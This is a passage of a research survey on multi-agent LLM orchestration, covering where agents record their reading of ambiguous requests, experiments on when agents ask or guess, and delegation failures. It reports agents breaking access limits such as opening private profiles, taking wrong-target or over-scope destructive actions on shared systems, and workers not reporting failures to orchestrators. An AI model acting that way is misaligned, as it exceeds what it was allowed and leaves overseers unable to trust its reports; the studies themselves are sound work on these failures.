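Under the constitution, passing a task down a chain of agents can't create approval authority that wasn't there at the top. If an agent without this authority relays an approval, the recipient should treat it as a report that someone approved, and should check it against other information when the consequences are serious. Claude should also write its instructions to other agents so that they can easily verify any approvals. The subagent with the brief for reading C would therefore have good grounds to ask who had agreed to close the files. The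 one with the brief for reading A probably wouldn't, since booking 40 appointments in a clinic's spare sessions doesn't seem to need special permission.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, ranks OpenAI's own rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, but an instruction with authority can give them some, as when a user tells the model to follow the steps in an attached file. This implies that a brief's authority depends largely on how the harness delivers it. A brief that reaches the subagent as a user message has a user's authority, but the same brief in a tool output has none unless an instruction with authority grants it.

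Both documents help most when a model's context contains two conflicting instructions. A subagent given only its brief has just one. Attaching the person's original message would let the subagent detect a conflict, but the builder would then have to decide how much authority to give that message. AOrchestra's GAIA prompt includes the original question "for reference" and tells the subagent to focus on completing "YOUR TASK above". In effect, this tells the subagent to follow the orchestrator if the two differ.

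### Where each system keeps its interpretation

The systems described so far differ in whether the interpretation can be read in one place and whether a person gets to see it while it is still easy to change. The last column covers only the opportunities each design provides, since a developer can usually add others.

| System | Where the interpretation is recorded | Who can read it | When a person can change it |
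|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Requirements document | Later agents, and anyone who opens the saved file | After a run, by editing the file, or during one by taking over an agent's role |
| Kiro and Spec Kit | Requirements document | The developer and the coding agent | Between stages, before the agent writes code |
| AutoGen | Spread across the conversation | Every agent in the chat, and a person who follows it | Whenever the user proxy asks for input |
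| Magentic-One, as published | Task ledger and round-by-round instructions | The orchestrator and probably the workers | No set point |
| Magentic in Microsoft Agent Framework | The same | The orchestrator, and a reviewer who sees the plan | Before work starts and after a stall, if plan review is on |
| Anthropic's research system | The lead agent's saved plan and its briefs | The lead agent has the plan, and each subagent has its own brief | No set point before the final report |
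| Claude Code | The main conversation, any approved plan, and the briefs | The person and the main agent, while a subagent normally has only its brief | Before work starts, in plan mode |
| Kimi Code, as run for *MS-Eval* | The main agent's context and its briefs | The main agent, and each subagent for its own brief | No set point |
| SemaClaw | Task graph | The scheduler, and anyone who inspects the graph | When an agent asks for clarification or permission |
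| AOrchestra | The instruction and context of each delegation, with the reasoning kept separately | The orchestrator has everything, and the subagent lacks the reasoning | No set point |
| *HTN-Orchestrate* | Network of tasks and subtasks | The Planner, and local orchestrators for the parts that concern them | No set point |
| *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* | Graph of subtasks | The planner, and workers for the subtasks they receive | No set point |

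## Experiments on ambiguous requests: when agents guess and when they ask

An orchestrator that can ask the person what they meant still has to notice when it should. In 2026, several research groups tested whether agents do this. They took tasks with a known correct outcome, removed part of the instructions or made it vague, and recorded whether the agents asked for clarification or guessed.

### Unclear goals and unclear limits

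AM-Bench, the source of the earlier table of ambiguous and missing information, is the largest experiment described here. Huang and colleagues adapted its 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks. The tasks include setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each has one fully specified version and six in which the goal, context or constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

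A program checked whether the agent completed the original task and obeyed the original limits, such as which files it could open. The program applied these limits even when the agent's instructions left them out.

| What was unclear | Completed the task | Obeyed the limits | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
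| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but they cut compliance with the constraints by 73.0 points.

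Unclear constraints matter more when the agent's choices are hidden, because the work looks finished. A person who asked for three meeting slots gets them, but cannot tell from the slots that the agent read a private profile to find them. In an access-log task, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 12 reports across two harnesses, half with full instructions and half with ambiguous constraints. The reports were byte-for-byte identical, even though the agent had broken the access rules in five of the 12 runs.

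An unclear goal can also lead to work that only looks finished. AM-Bench's completion figures don't show this because they count only runs that produced the one result the researchers had in mind. An agent that writes a good paragraph about a file has not completed the task if the person wanted a line count. Huang and colleagues examined GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness more closely and found that only about a quarter of its runs with an ambiguous goal lacked the task's final action. Most of the others probably submitted something, and the person would have had to notice that it was wrong.

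The figures for missing constraints reflect careless requests more than careless agents. In the scheduling task, the full instructions forbid opening private profiles, and the tool that opens them carries a warning. The missing-constraint version removes both the ban and the warning and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opens a profile is arguably following its instructions.

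Ambiguous constraints are a fairer test because a request that still rules out clearly secret material gives a careful agent a reason to stop and check. Across all tasks with such constraints, agents asked for clarification in 5.8% of runs and broke the constraints in more than half.

When the context was unclear, agents tended to search. They used an average of 66,600 more tokens per run than with full instructions, and the researchers think the agents may have used many of these tokens to find and compare possible sources. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full instructions, but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models when the researchers averaged over the six kinds of gap.

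### What the questions could have recovered

Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so a run that sensibly stopped to ask usually counts as incomplete. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues calculated

J_clar = (1 − C)J + CF.

Here J is 1 if the run completed the task within the limits and 0 if it didn't. C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't. F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the fully specified version of the same task, averaged over three runs. A run without a question keeps its actual result, and a run with a question is scored at the agent's average success rate with full instructions.

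Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times. It succeeds twice without asking, fails five times without asking, and stops to ask three times. Runs that stop to ask score zero, so its observed success rate is 2/10. With full instructions it succeeds in two runs out of three, so F is 2/3. The estimate scores each of the three runs that asked as 2/3 instead of zero, which gives (2 + 3 × 2/3)/10, or 4/10. The five runs that failed without asking still score zero.

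When goals are missing, the estimated success rate is 36.6%, up from 12.5%. When constraints are missing, it is only 3.2%, up from 0.0%. If every agent had asked, the estimate would equal the 76.5% achieved with full instructions, so the small gain for constraints is mostly due to how rarely agents asked about them.

Even the 3.2% is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the reply restores all the missing information and doesn't count any limit the agent broke before asking. If an agent opens the private profile and then asks whether that was allowed, the formula scores it as if it had never opened the profile.

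Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of underspecified runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A company's choice of harness therefore affects how often its agents guess, whichever model it uses.

### Acting on the wrong thing

Agents that administer software systems can do more damage by guessing, because they delete, restart and reroute things that other people depend on. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 kinds of task, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository or restarting a service. Each is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour.

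They wrote 32 instructions for each kind of task, 2,208 in all, by varying three things:

- how clearly the instruction states the action, in four steps
- how clearly it identifies the object, in four steps from a full name to a phrase such as "the old one"
- whether the action affects a contained test system or a shared system that customers may rely on

The rest of the setting stayed the same. A program compared the system's state before and after each run. It counted a wrong-target action if the agent changed an object other than the intended one, and an over-scope action if the agent did something broader or more destructive than the task needed.

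Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness. In the runs where agents acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% involved at least one of these errors, depending on the combination. (The abstract gives this as a share of all runs, but over all runs the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.)

Agents did worst when the request was vague about which object to act on. In the runs where they acted, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time when the object was fully named, but 8.6% of the time when its description was vaguest. Agents still acted on the vaguest descriptions in 36.4% to 81.3% of runs, usually after finding a plausible candidate nearby.

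The possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. This is striking, but the instructions described only two levels of risk, several of the combinations used small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers had turned off every request for human approval.

Agents asked more often as the object of a request became vaguer, but their rate of asking did not rise steadily as the action became vaguer. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs when the action was clearest, 63.1% at the third level of vagueness, and 49.6% when the action was vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing object is easy to ask about because the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the person meant. If the whole purpose is vague, the agent has nothing so definite to ask about.

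An orchestrator at the clinic might follow the same pattern. If it found two waiting lists in the records, it would probably ask which one the manager meant. It would be less likely to ask whether "cut" meant removing names or shortening the wait, although the answer determines who gets treated.

### Norms that nobody states

People leave some limits unstated because they assume everyone knows them. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether planners respect such limits in 550 simulated scenes. Each scene is shown from the viewpoint of a robot with an everyday goal, such as reaching the other side of a road. The robot can reach the goal in an acceptable way, such as using the crossing, or an unacceptable one, such as walking through traffic. A model looks at the scene and writes the whole sequence of actions.

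GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the unstated norm in 24.7%. The most common outcome, in 779 of the 1,650 trials, was that they reached the goal but broke the norm. In the scenes about dirty dishes, they reached the goal 64.7% of the time and never washed up afterwards.

Reminding the planners of a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. So the planners could often follow a norm when reminded of it.

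A further test of Gemini 3 Pro alone helps explain why the models didn't follow the norm unprompted. When Zhao and colleagues gave the model five general norms retrieved from a large database, compliance rose only from 21.6% to 24.5%. When they gave it a written description of the relevant objects and people in the scene, without any norm, compliance rose to 67.1%. The model could apparently apply the norms without being given them, but failed to identify the facts that made them relevant.

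If that carries over to office work, a standing instruction to "treat patients fairly" would do little for the clinic. Stating in the orchestrator's context that 20 patients have waited over 30 weeks would help more.

The scenes are synthetic and short, though, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that norms differ between cultures. Stating a rule also made planners more likely to follow the norm at the expense of the goal, or the reverse. Even with the exact rule, they followed the norm and achieved the goal in only 50.6% of trials.

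### Giving agents someone to ask

Pu, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured in *LHAW* what happens when someone does answer an agent's questions. They started with clear tasks from three benchmarks and had a model pick out pieces of information that could be deleted. They removed one or two pieces at a time and ran agents on the resulting tasks to see whether the missing information mattered. This gave them 285 underspecified tasks. Agents could use a tool called ask_user to question a simulated user, a language model that had the original task and answered only questions about the deleted information.

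On 100 tasks that required many different tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every original task. It succeeded on 47% after the deletions and on 78% when it could ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of trials and improved from 42% to 74%. On software repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials and improved from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%. These models are now about a year old, but the gains are large enough to show that asking can help a lot.

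The answers didn't restore most agents' original performance, partly because many questions were poor. According to a model that graded the questions, agents often combined several into one, and GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked any.

Pu and colleagues then varied how burdensome asking a question seemed by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of three statements about the user. They ran 300 trials with each statement.

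| What the model read about the user | Questions asked | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting with you, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy and not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 points |

The score is the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passed. Without questions, it was 39.3%. The model asked the busy user less than half as many questions as the waiting user and still kept about two thirds of the gain, so it seems to have dropped the less useful questions first. But the descriptions also told the model when to ask, so the test partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

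The researchers compared four prompting styles and found that agents asked the most questions when prompted to plan before acting. They suggest that planning reveals uncertainty. This would be good news for orchestrators, which plan by design, but the evidence is weak. The paper reports that the planning agents asked in 80% of trials, but its main results show the same model asking in 87% of trials on the same benchmark without that prompt.

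LHAW also leaves out the cases most like the clinic's. The researchers discarded any deletion that turned the task into a different but sensible one. Their example is "Find me all users between the age of 18-34", which becomes "Find me all users". An agent that receives the shorter request will carry it out well without knowing that the person wanted something narrower. Such requests are useless for measuring whether agents fail without the missing information, but they are how hidden interpretive choices arise.

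### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that asked about everything would be useless, so agents need a rule for when to ask. Pu and colleagues state the principle that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information outweighs the burden of getting it, but they leave the full calculation to future work.

Let p(r) be the probability that the person wants reading r, L(a, r) the loss if the agent acts on reading a when the person wants r, and k the loss from asking a question. The expected loss from acting on a is the sum of p(r) × L(a, r) over all readings. If the person always answers truthfully, the agent should ask whenever k is smaller than the lowest expected loss from acting now. The earlier calculation about training an orchestrator to ask was a special case in which every wrong guess was equally bad.

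In the clinic example, interrupting the manager with a question counts as one unit of loss, so k = 1. Suppose the orchestrator estimates a 60% chance that the manager wants the fewest names (reading A), a 30% chance that they want to deal with the longest waits first (B), and a 10% chance that they want to close the files of people who never replied (C). The losses below are also invented.

| The orchestrator acts on | Loss if the manager wants A | Loss if B | Loss if C | Expected loss |
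|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 4 | 3.4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6.4 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 0 | 36.0 |

Wrongly closing files has a high loss because patients drop off the list and may not find out for months. Acting on A, the most likely reading, has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.4. Asking a question has a loss of 1, so the orchestrator should ask. If the manager were in surgery all day and an interruption had a loss of 5, the orchestrator should go ahead with A.

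When mistakes are serious, the orchestrator should ask even if it is fairly sure. Even without C, it should ask as long as B has more than a 10% chance of being right, because at 10% the expected loss from guessing wrong (0.1 × 10) equals the loss from asking (1).

The most likely reading can be the wrong one to act on. Suppose the orchestrator finds a memo about tidying the clinic's records and now assigns a probability of 80% to C, 15% to A and 5% to B. Acting on C has an expected loss of 0.2 × 40 = 8, while acting on A has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.7. If nobody can answer a question, the orchestrator should act on A and book the routine patients, even though the manager probably meant C.

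The orchestrator can also use the rule to compare questions. Under the first set of probabilities, it might ask only, "Do you want me to close the files of people who didn't reply?" There is a 10% chance of a yes, which would settle what the manager wants. After a no, A still has an expected loss of about 3.3, because the manager might want B. The average expected loss after the answer is therefore 0.9 × 3.33, or 3.0. That is only 0.4 lower than before, which is less than the penalty of 1 for asking, so the question isn't worth asking. Asking "Should I aim for fewer names or shorter waits, or do you just want the list tidied?" would remove the whole 3.4.

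Someone still has to choose the losses, and that choice is a value judgment. An orchestrator that treats long waits as minor might assign a loss of 2 where the table has 10. Acting on A would then have an expected loss of 1.0, and asking would be no better. It also matters whose losses count, since the manager may barely notice a wrongly closed file that makes the patient lose their place in the queue.

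The rule also works only for readings the orchestrator has thought of. If the orchestrator never considers that "cut" might mean shorter waits, B has no probability and adds nothing to the expected loss. AM-Bench's agents probably had a similar problem when a constraint was missing, since they had no second possibility to weigh.

Real agents don't seem to give equal weight to the burden of asking and the harm of a wrong guess. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked far less when Pu and colleagues made questions seem more burdensome, but the agents that Ji and colleagues tested hardly changed their behaviour when a mistake would have affected a shared system. These were different models on different tasks, so the comparison is loose. If the pattern holds, telling an orchestrator that the user is busy could be risky, because the orchestrator would ask fewer questions without becoming more careful about dangerous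 guesses.

### Training a model to ask

Asking well requires recognising that a question is needed and choosing one whose answer will help. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train these two skills with separate rewards in a method called CIGAsk. The model answers questions about tables and texts, and may first ask for clarification from a simulated user who knows what the questioner meant.

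In one example, a user asked for "the operating loss carryforward amount", but the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model that had only been prompted to clarify asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The model trained with CIGAsk asked, "Which period are you asking about?", learned that it was 2019, and answered correctly.

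The reward for choosing a good question is called counterfactual information gain:

IG = log P(y | conversation with the reply) − log P(y | same conversation without the reply).

Here y is the correct answer, and P is the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives it. If the frozen copy gives the correct answer with probability 0.2 without the user's reply and 0.8 with it, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the reply only repeats the request, the probability stays about the same, so the question's gain is about zero. Training caps very large and very small gains, then multiplies the result by 0.3.

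The reward for asking at the right time uses labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly adds nothing to the ordinary reward for a good answer.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,952 questions about financial reports. A 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous requests and 26.0% of the clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 for overlap with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.581 before this stage of training. When the researchers prompted the untrained model to choose between asking and answering, it asked about clear requests more often than ambiguous ones.

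Both rewards contributed. Without the timing bonus, the model asked about only 17.1% of the ambiguous requests. Without the information-gain reward, it still asked about most of them, but its answers after asking scored lower (0.700 against 0.768).

The model asks about 26.0% of clear requests, and only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. A clinic manager might soon stop reading its questions carefully.

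The bonus also doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A model that fails to ask loses 0.3 whether the wrong guess would misquote a figure or delete a patient's record. CIGAsk therefore teaches a model to recognise ambiguity and find out what is missing, but not to weigh the losses in the clinic's table.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a similar reward for agents that act through tools. They train a second model, the clarifier, which watches an agent handle customer-service tasks. After each tool call, the clarifier can ask the simulated customer a question or stay silent. Its reward is the change in the probability it assigns to the customer's true goal, and silence earns zero. The customer reveals details only in reply to specific questions, so that the clarifier can't earn rewards by asking vague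 ones.

Across five agents, the clarifier raised the success rate by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps per task on average. In one set of tests with a small model as the clarifier, the agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without a clarifier and 17.8% with the trained one. An untrained clarifier asked three times as often as the trained one, and the agent succeeded on 14.9% of tasks, slightly fewer than with no clarifier. These are small differences on hard tasks, but they suggest that extra questions don't help unless the answers are informative.

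The two groups disagree about which model should judge a question. Li and colleagues found that the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607 when the model in training scored its own questions, because its standard kept shifting as it learned. Deng and colleagues had the clarifier score its own questions so that the reward would reflect its own uncertainty, and it still improved. The tasks are too different to show which approach is better.

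Timing could be a bigger problem for an orchestrator. The clarifier asks questions only after a tool call, which is fine if the call was a failed search but too late if the first call closed a patient's file.

### People who have not decided

All of these experiments involve a single agent, or one agent with a clarifier, so they apply to orchestrators only by inference. The inference is fairly strong for an orchestrator's first step, because an orchestrator also reads a request and decides whether to ask. NormAct's planners are especially similar to orchestrators, since they write a whole plan before any work starts. The inference is weaker once work has started, because a single agent that opens the waiting list sees the 30-week waits itself, while an orchestrator may see only what a worker chose to report.

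A more basic limit is that the request in every experiment has a correct interpretation. The researchers either wrote full instructions and then removed part of them, or decided the right norm or answer in advance. When an experiment includes a simulated user, that user always has a definite goal.

The clinic manager may not have a settled preference. Someone who types "Cut our waiting list by summer" between two meetings may never have considered whether ending one long wait is worth leaving three more names on the list. The probabilities in the clinic's table would then describe a preference that doesn't exist yet, and the information-gain methods would have no correct answer to reward. A question could still help by prompting the manager to decide, but its wording could affect the decision. "Shall I book the 40 patients who need the shortest appointments?" makes it easy to say yes. A manager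 who reads that this would leave 20 people waiting more than 30 weeks might choose differently.

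## What is lost between the plan and the work: experiments and failure traces

A manager who states a goal clearly still depends on the orchestrator to pass it on. The orchestrator may add something the manager never said or leave out something the worker needs, and an agent may drift from its own plan. Researchers have studied these problems by running the same tasks with and without delegation, and by reading traces of failed runs.

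### Adding a worker to a simple search

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested whether delegation helps models look up facts on the web. The facts were the release years of books, the ages at which Nobel laureates won, countries' economic growth rates, and the launch years of products. Most requests asked for four or five unrelated facts, which should suit delegation because each worker can look up one.

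The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, in four set-ups. The model answered from memory, searched the web itself, sent every fact to a worker (forced delegation), or chose which facts to send (optional delegation). In both delegation set-ups, the orchestrator could not search the web. Its workers ran on the same model, started with an empty context, and returned only a final answer.

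Some of the facts were old enough to have appeared in the models' training data, while others became available only after the knowledge cutoff.

| Set-up | Accuracy on facts from before the cutoff | Accuracy on facts from after it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The experiments compared each form of delegation with a single agent in 32 settings, covering four models, four datasets and two periods. Optional delegation did worse than the single agent in 22 settings and better in 7. Forced delegation did worse in 21 and better in 10. Many of these differences are small, and the newer Nobel set covers only 24 laureates, so these counts matter less than where the large losses occurred. On growth rates for 2025, GPT-5's score fell from 0.89 with the single agent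 to 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. Qwen, the weakest searcher, did better with forced delegation than with the single agent in six of its eight settings.

### How a book became a film

*The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. When a user asked for its release year, the orchestrator, GPT-5, told its worker to date "the most notable film or short film titled exactly" *The Calamity Club*. The novel appeared three times in the worker's search results, but the worker guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that as the answer.

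In another run the title was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 instead asked a worker for the year of Lord Huron's song of the same name, and the worker correctly answered 2015. Checking that answer against the worker's brief would not have revealed the mistake.

These requests were slightly less clear than they look. The prompt that Stojanovska and colleagues quote asks for the release year "for each of the following" and then lists titles without mentioning books, so the orchestrator had to decide what kind of work each title was. The other titles were all books too, which was a clue. The orchestrator could see the list, but the worker received one title with the wrong label.

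To measure how often this happened, another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compared the first brief for each book with the user's question and identified what the orchestrator had added. For older books, GPT-5 under forced delegation stated the medium, such as "novel" or "film", in up to 98% of briefs, and 93% of those additions were right. For the 2026 books, only 6% of these additions were right under forced delegation and 4% under optional delegation. When GPT-5 searched for itself, 63% of the media it added to its first search were right.

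The other orchestrators also did badly on new books. Between 16% and 53% of the media that gpt-oss and Qwen added were right, and none of Claude's were. Whenever an orchestrator named an author for a 2026 book, it was wrong. However, these percentages cover only the details that orchestrators added, and they added less identifying detail to unfamiliar books. The labels also came from a model, and the reported human check was of whether two searches were the same, not of these labels.

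The instructions may be partly to blame. The researchers told their orchestrators to make each subproblem "self-contained", which is also the usual advice for briefs. When an orchestrator passes on a title it has never seen, it may add a description to meet that requirement. The single agent had no such instruction. But nobody tested the orchestrators without it, so this is only a plausible explanation.

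Forbidding additions to the brief could also do harm. In one run the orchestrator named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the worker find the right book. Adding "film" caused trouble because the brief presented a guess as part of the question. This is a small-scale example of what March and Simon call uncertainty absorption. A brief that read "possibly a film" would have left the worker free to report a novel. The information inequality limits how much a brief can convey about a person's wish, and the briefs that said "film" were less useful than the bare title would have been.

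### What the worker doesn't report

The growth-rate questions are a better test of how delegation works when the request is clear, because a country, a year and a measure leave little to interpret. Much of the trouble with these questions seems to have arisen when results were passed back to the agent that delegated the work.

Websites often refuse automated visits. When this happened, a single agent still got about 73% of the affected facts right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. A single agent can see which page failed and try another, while an orchestrator knows only what its worker mentions. In one run the orchestrator told a worker to use the World Bank's website. The worker couldn't open the page and didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that met the same obstacle. (The comparison is loose, because the facts behind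 blocked pages may have been harder in some set-ups than in others.)

Telling workers to report pages they can't open was only a partial remedy for GPT-5. Its accuracy on growth rates under forced delegation rose from 0.35 to 0.44, still far below the 0.89 it reached alone. With the same instruction, the accuracy of gpt-oss fell from 0.73 to 0.64.

The orchestrator also has to believe the worker's report. One gpt-oss worker correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator believed it was 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Such challenges to correct answers were rare, at 0.3% or less. More often, the orchestrator sent out the same task again, after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones.

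### Labelling what went wrong

Because the model, the questions and the search tool stayed the same, Stojanovska and colleagues can attribute most of the difference in accuracy to delegation. The tradeoff is that the task is very simple. Looking up five unrelated facts involves none of the dependencies between subtasks that make a real project hard to coordinate. Traces from longer and more varied work can fill that gap, but a person or model has to decide what went wrong in each run, and when there are thousands of runs, a model usually does it.

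*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known collection of failure traces. Six experts read 150 traces and sorted the problems they found into 14 failure modes. To test the definitions, annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems, including MetaGPT, Magentic-One and AG2 (formerly AutoGen). Its agreement with the human labels was 0.77.

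| Failure mode (selected) | Share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Not recognising that the task is finished | 12.4% |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| Checking the result wrongly | 9.1% |
| Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
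| Withholding information from another agent | 0.85% |

The shares for all 14 modes add up to 100%, so 6.8% is the share of failures in which an agent didn't ask, not the share of runs. The figure also includes agents that should have asked another agent rather than the user. In one of the seven systems, a supervisor holds the user's passwords and each worker has to request the ones it needs. A worker that doesn't ask counts as a failure even though it hasn't misunderstood the user.

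The 11.8% has a similar problem. Asked for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, ChatDev wrote a program that picks from a fixed list, which is one reasonable reading of the request. The researchers then explicitly ruled out a fixed word bank, and ChatDev used one anyway. Only the second run clearly disobeys the specification. Cemri and colleagues attribute this failure mode to a mixture of system design, poor user prompts, and the model's limits.

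Both figures probably leave out misreadings like those in the clinic. Annotators mark what looks wrong in a trace, and a plausible misreading carried out competently doesn't look wrong, just as no one could tell from AM-Bench's identical reports which runs had broken the rules. Most of the tasks also came from benchmarks, so they had fairly definite answers.

In the same paper, Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents checked only superficial matters, such as whether the code compiled, even when their prompts asked for more. When the researchers added a step to ChatDev that checked the program against the task's high-level objective, its success rate on a set of programming tasks rose by 15.6%. Clearer role descriptions for the agents raised it by 9.4%. This small experiment used one system running on GPT-4o, but it suggests that comparing the work with the original goal catches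 errors that checks on the code miss.

MetaGPT's results suggest the same. It had 60–68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. The unchecked requirements document could explain some of the verification failures, but the failure labels are too broad to confirm this.

The shares may also differ in systems that brief each subagent separately. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy for agents that hold private information and work for different people, notes that the agents in each system Cemri and colleagues studied share an orchestrator and a workspace. It argues that three of the 14 failure modes, including repeated steps, don't arise when each agent holds its own context. Excluding those three from the counts would put disobeying the specification at about 15% of failures and failing to ask at about 9%.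 But the orchestrators in *Lost in Delegation* sent out finished tasks again even though their workers had separate contexts, so some form of repetition evidently still occurs.

### Wrong framings that survive discussion

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They ran 7,300 tasks in fields such as medicine, finance and coding, and analysed the 3,211 debates that went beyond one round and ended with a wrong answer.

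Models did most of the labelling. Three people each annotated a sample of 200 runs, and the automatic labels for the six broadest categories matched the labels they agreed on well, with an F1 score of 0.91. By these labels, 94.9% of the failed debates included a failure to correct a mistake, and 83.4% included a fault in how the group reached agreement.

Those percentages are high partly because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has necessarily failed to correct something. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative, because the model that labelled errors in that comparison wasn't told how each debate had ended. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the debates in each group. A wrong framing persisted through the discussion in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

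Even if every brief included the person's original message, as proposed, a worker might still stick to a wrong framing in its brief. The agents in a debate all answer the same original question, yet wrong framings often survive. The worker that went looking for a film saw the novel three times and didn't change course.

Putting the agents in a hierarchy made them switch answers less often, but it didn't reduce the overall failure rate or the rate of wrong framing. Giving them better evidence through a retrieval tool did reduce failures, from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that need several pieces of information.

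Pitre et al. and Cemri et al. agree that many failures come from how agents check and correct one another after the first mistake. In the earlier taxonomy, verification failures make up 23.5% of the total and failures between agents another 32%. We can't use either paper's figures to confirm the other's, because one set is percentages of all labelled failures and the other is percentages of failed runs, and because most debates have no orchestrator that hands out separate subtasks.

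### Asking at the handoff

If agents often fail to correct a bad message once it has spread, it makes sense to check each message first. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a module called AgentAsk to do this. They first had annotators classify the errors in messages between agents in 824 execution logs. The annotators found four types of error and agreed well (kappa = 0.84). The clinic examples are invented.

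| Type of error | Share | How it might look at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption, a wrong result passed on as true | 36.8% | A worker reports 12 complex patients when there are 20 |
| Data gap, a needed detail left out | 29.1% | The brief omits the 1 June deadline |
| Referential drift, one name used for different things | 27.3% | "The list" means the waiting list to one agent and the mailing list to another |
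| Capability gap, a task sent to the wrong agent | 6.8% | The booking worker has to judge which patients are medically urgent |

At each handoff, AgentAsk reads the message and its immediate context, then decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and how to word it. Lin and colleagues first trained it to imitate a stronger model's decisions, then used reinforcement learning. A question earns +1 if nothing at that handoff needs clarifying afterwards and −1 if another question is necessary. Not asking earns zero, and asking too often incurs a penalty. The module also gets a reward for the success of the whole task, which counts for more as training goes on. Failing to ask a necessary question therefore lowers its reward only if the task goes worse as a result.

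On five benchmarks, AgentAsk raised accuracy by at most 4.69% and added less than 10% to delay and cost.

AgentAsk questions other agents, so it can recover details the orchestrator knew but left out, such as the deadline, but not details the manager never gave the orchestrator. The clinic's brief for reading A also contains none of the four errors. Its numbers are right, its terms are clear, and the worker can do the job. If AgentAsk did ask which patients should come first, the orchestrator could reply "those who need one hour", making its guess look like a confirmed instruction.

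### When an agent departs from its own plan

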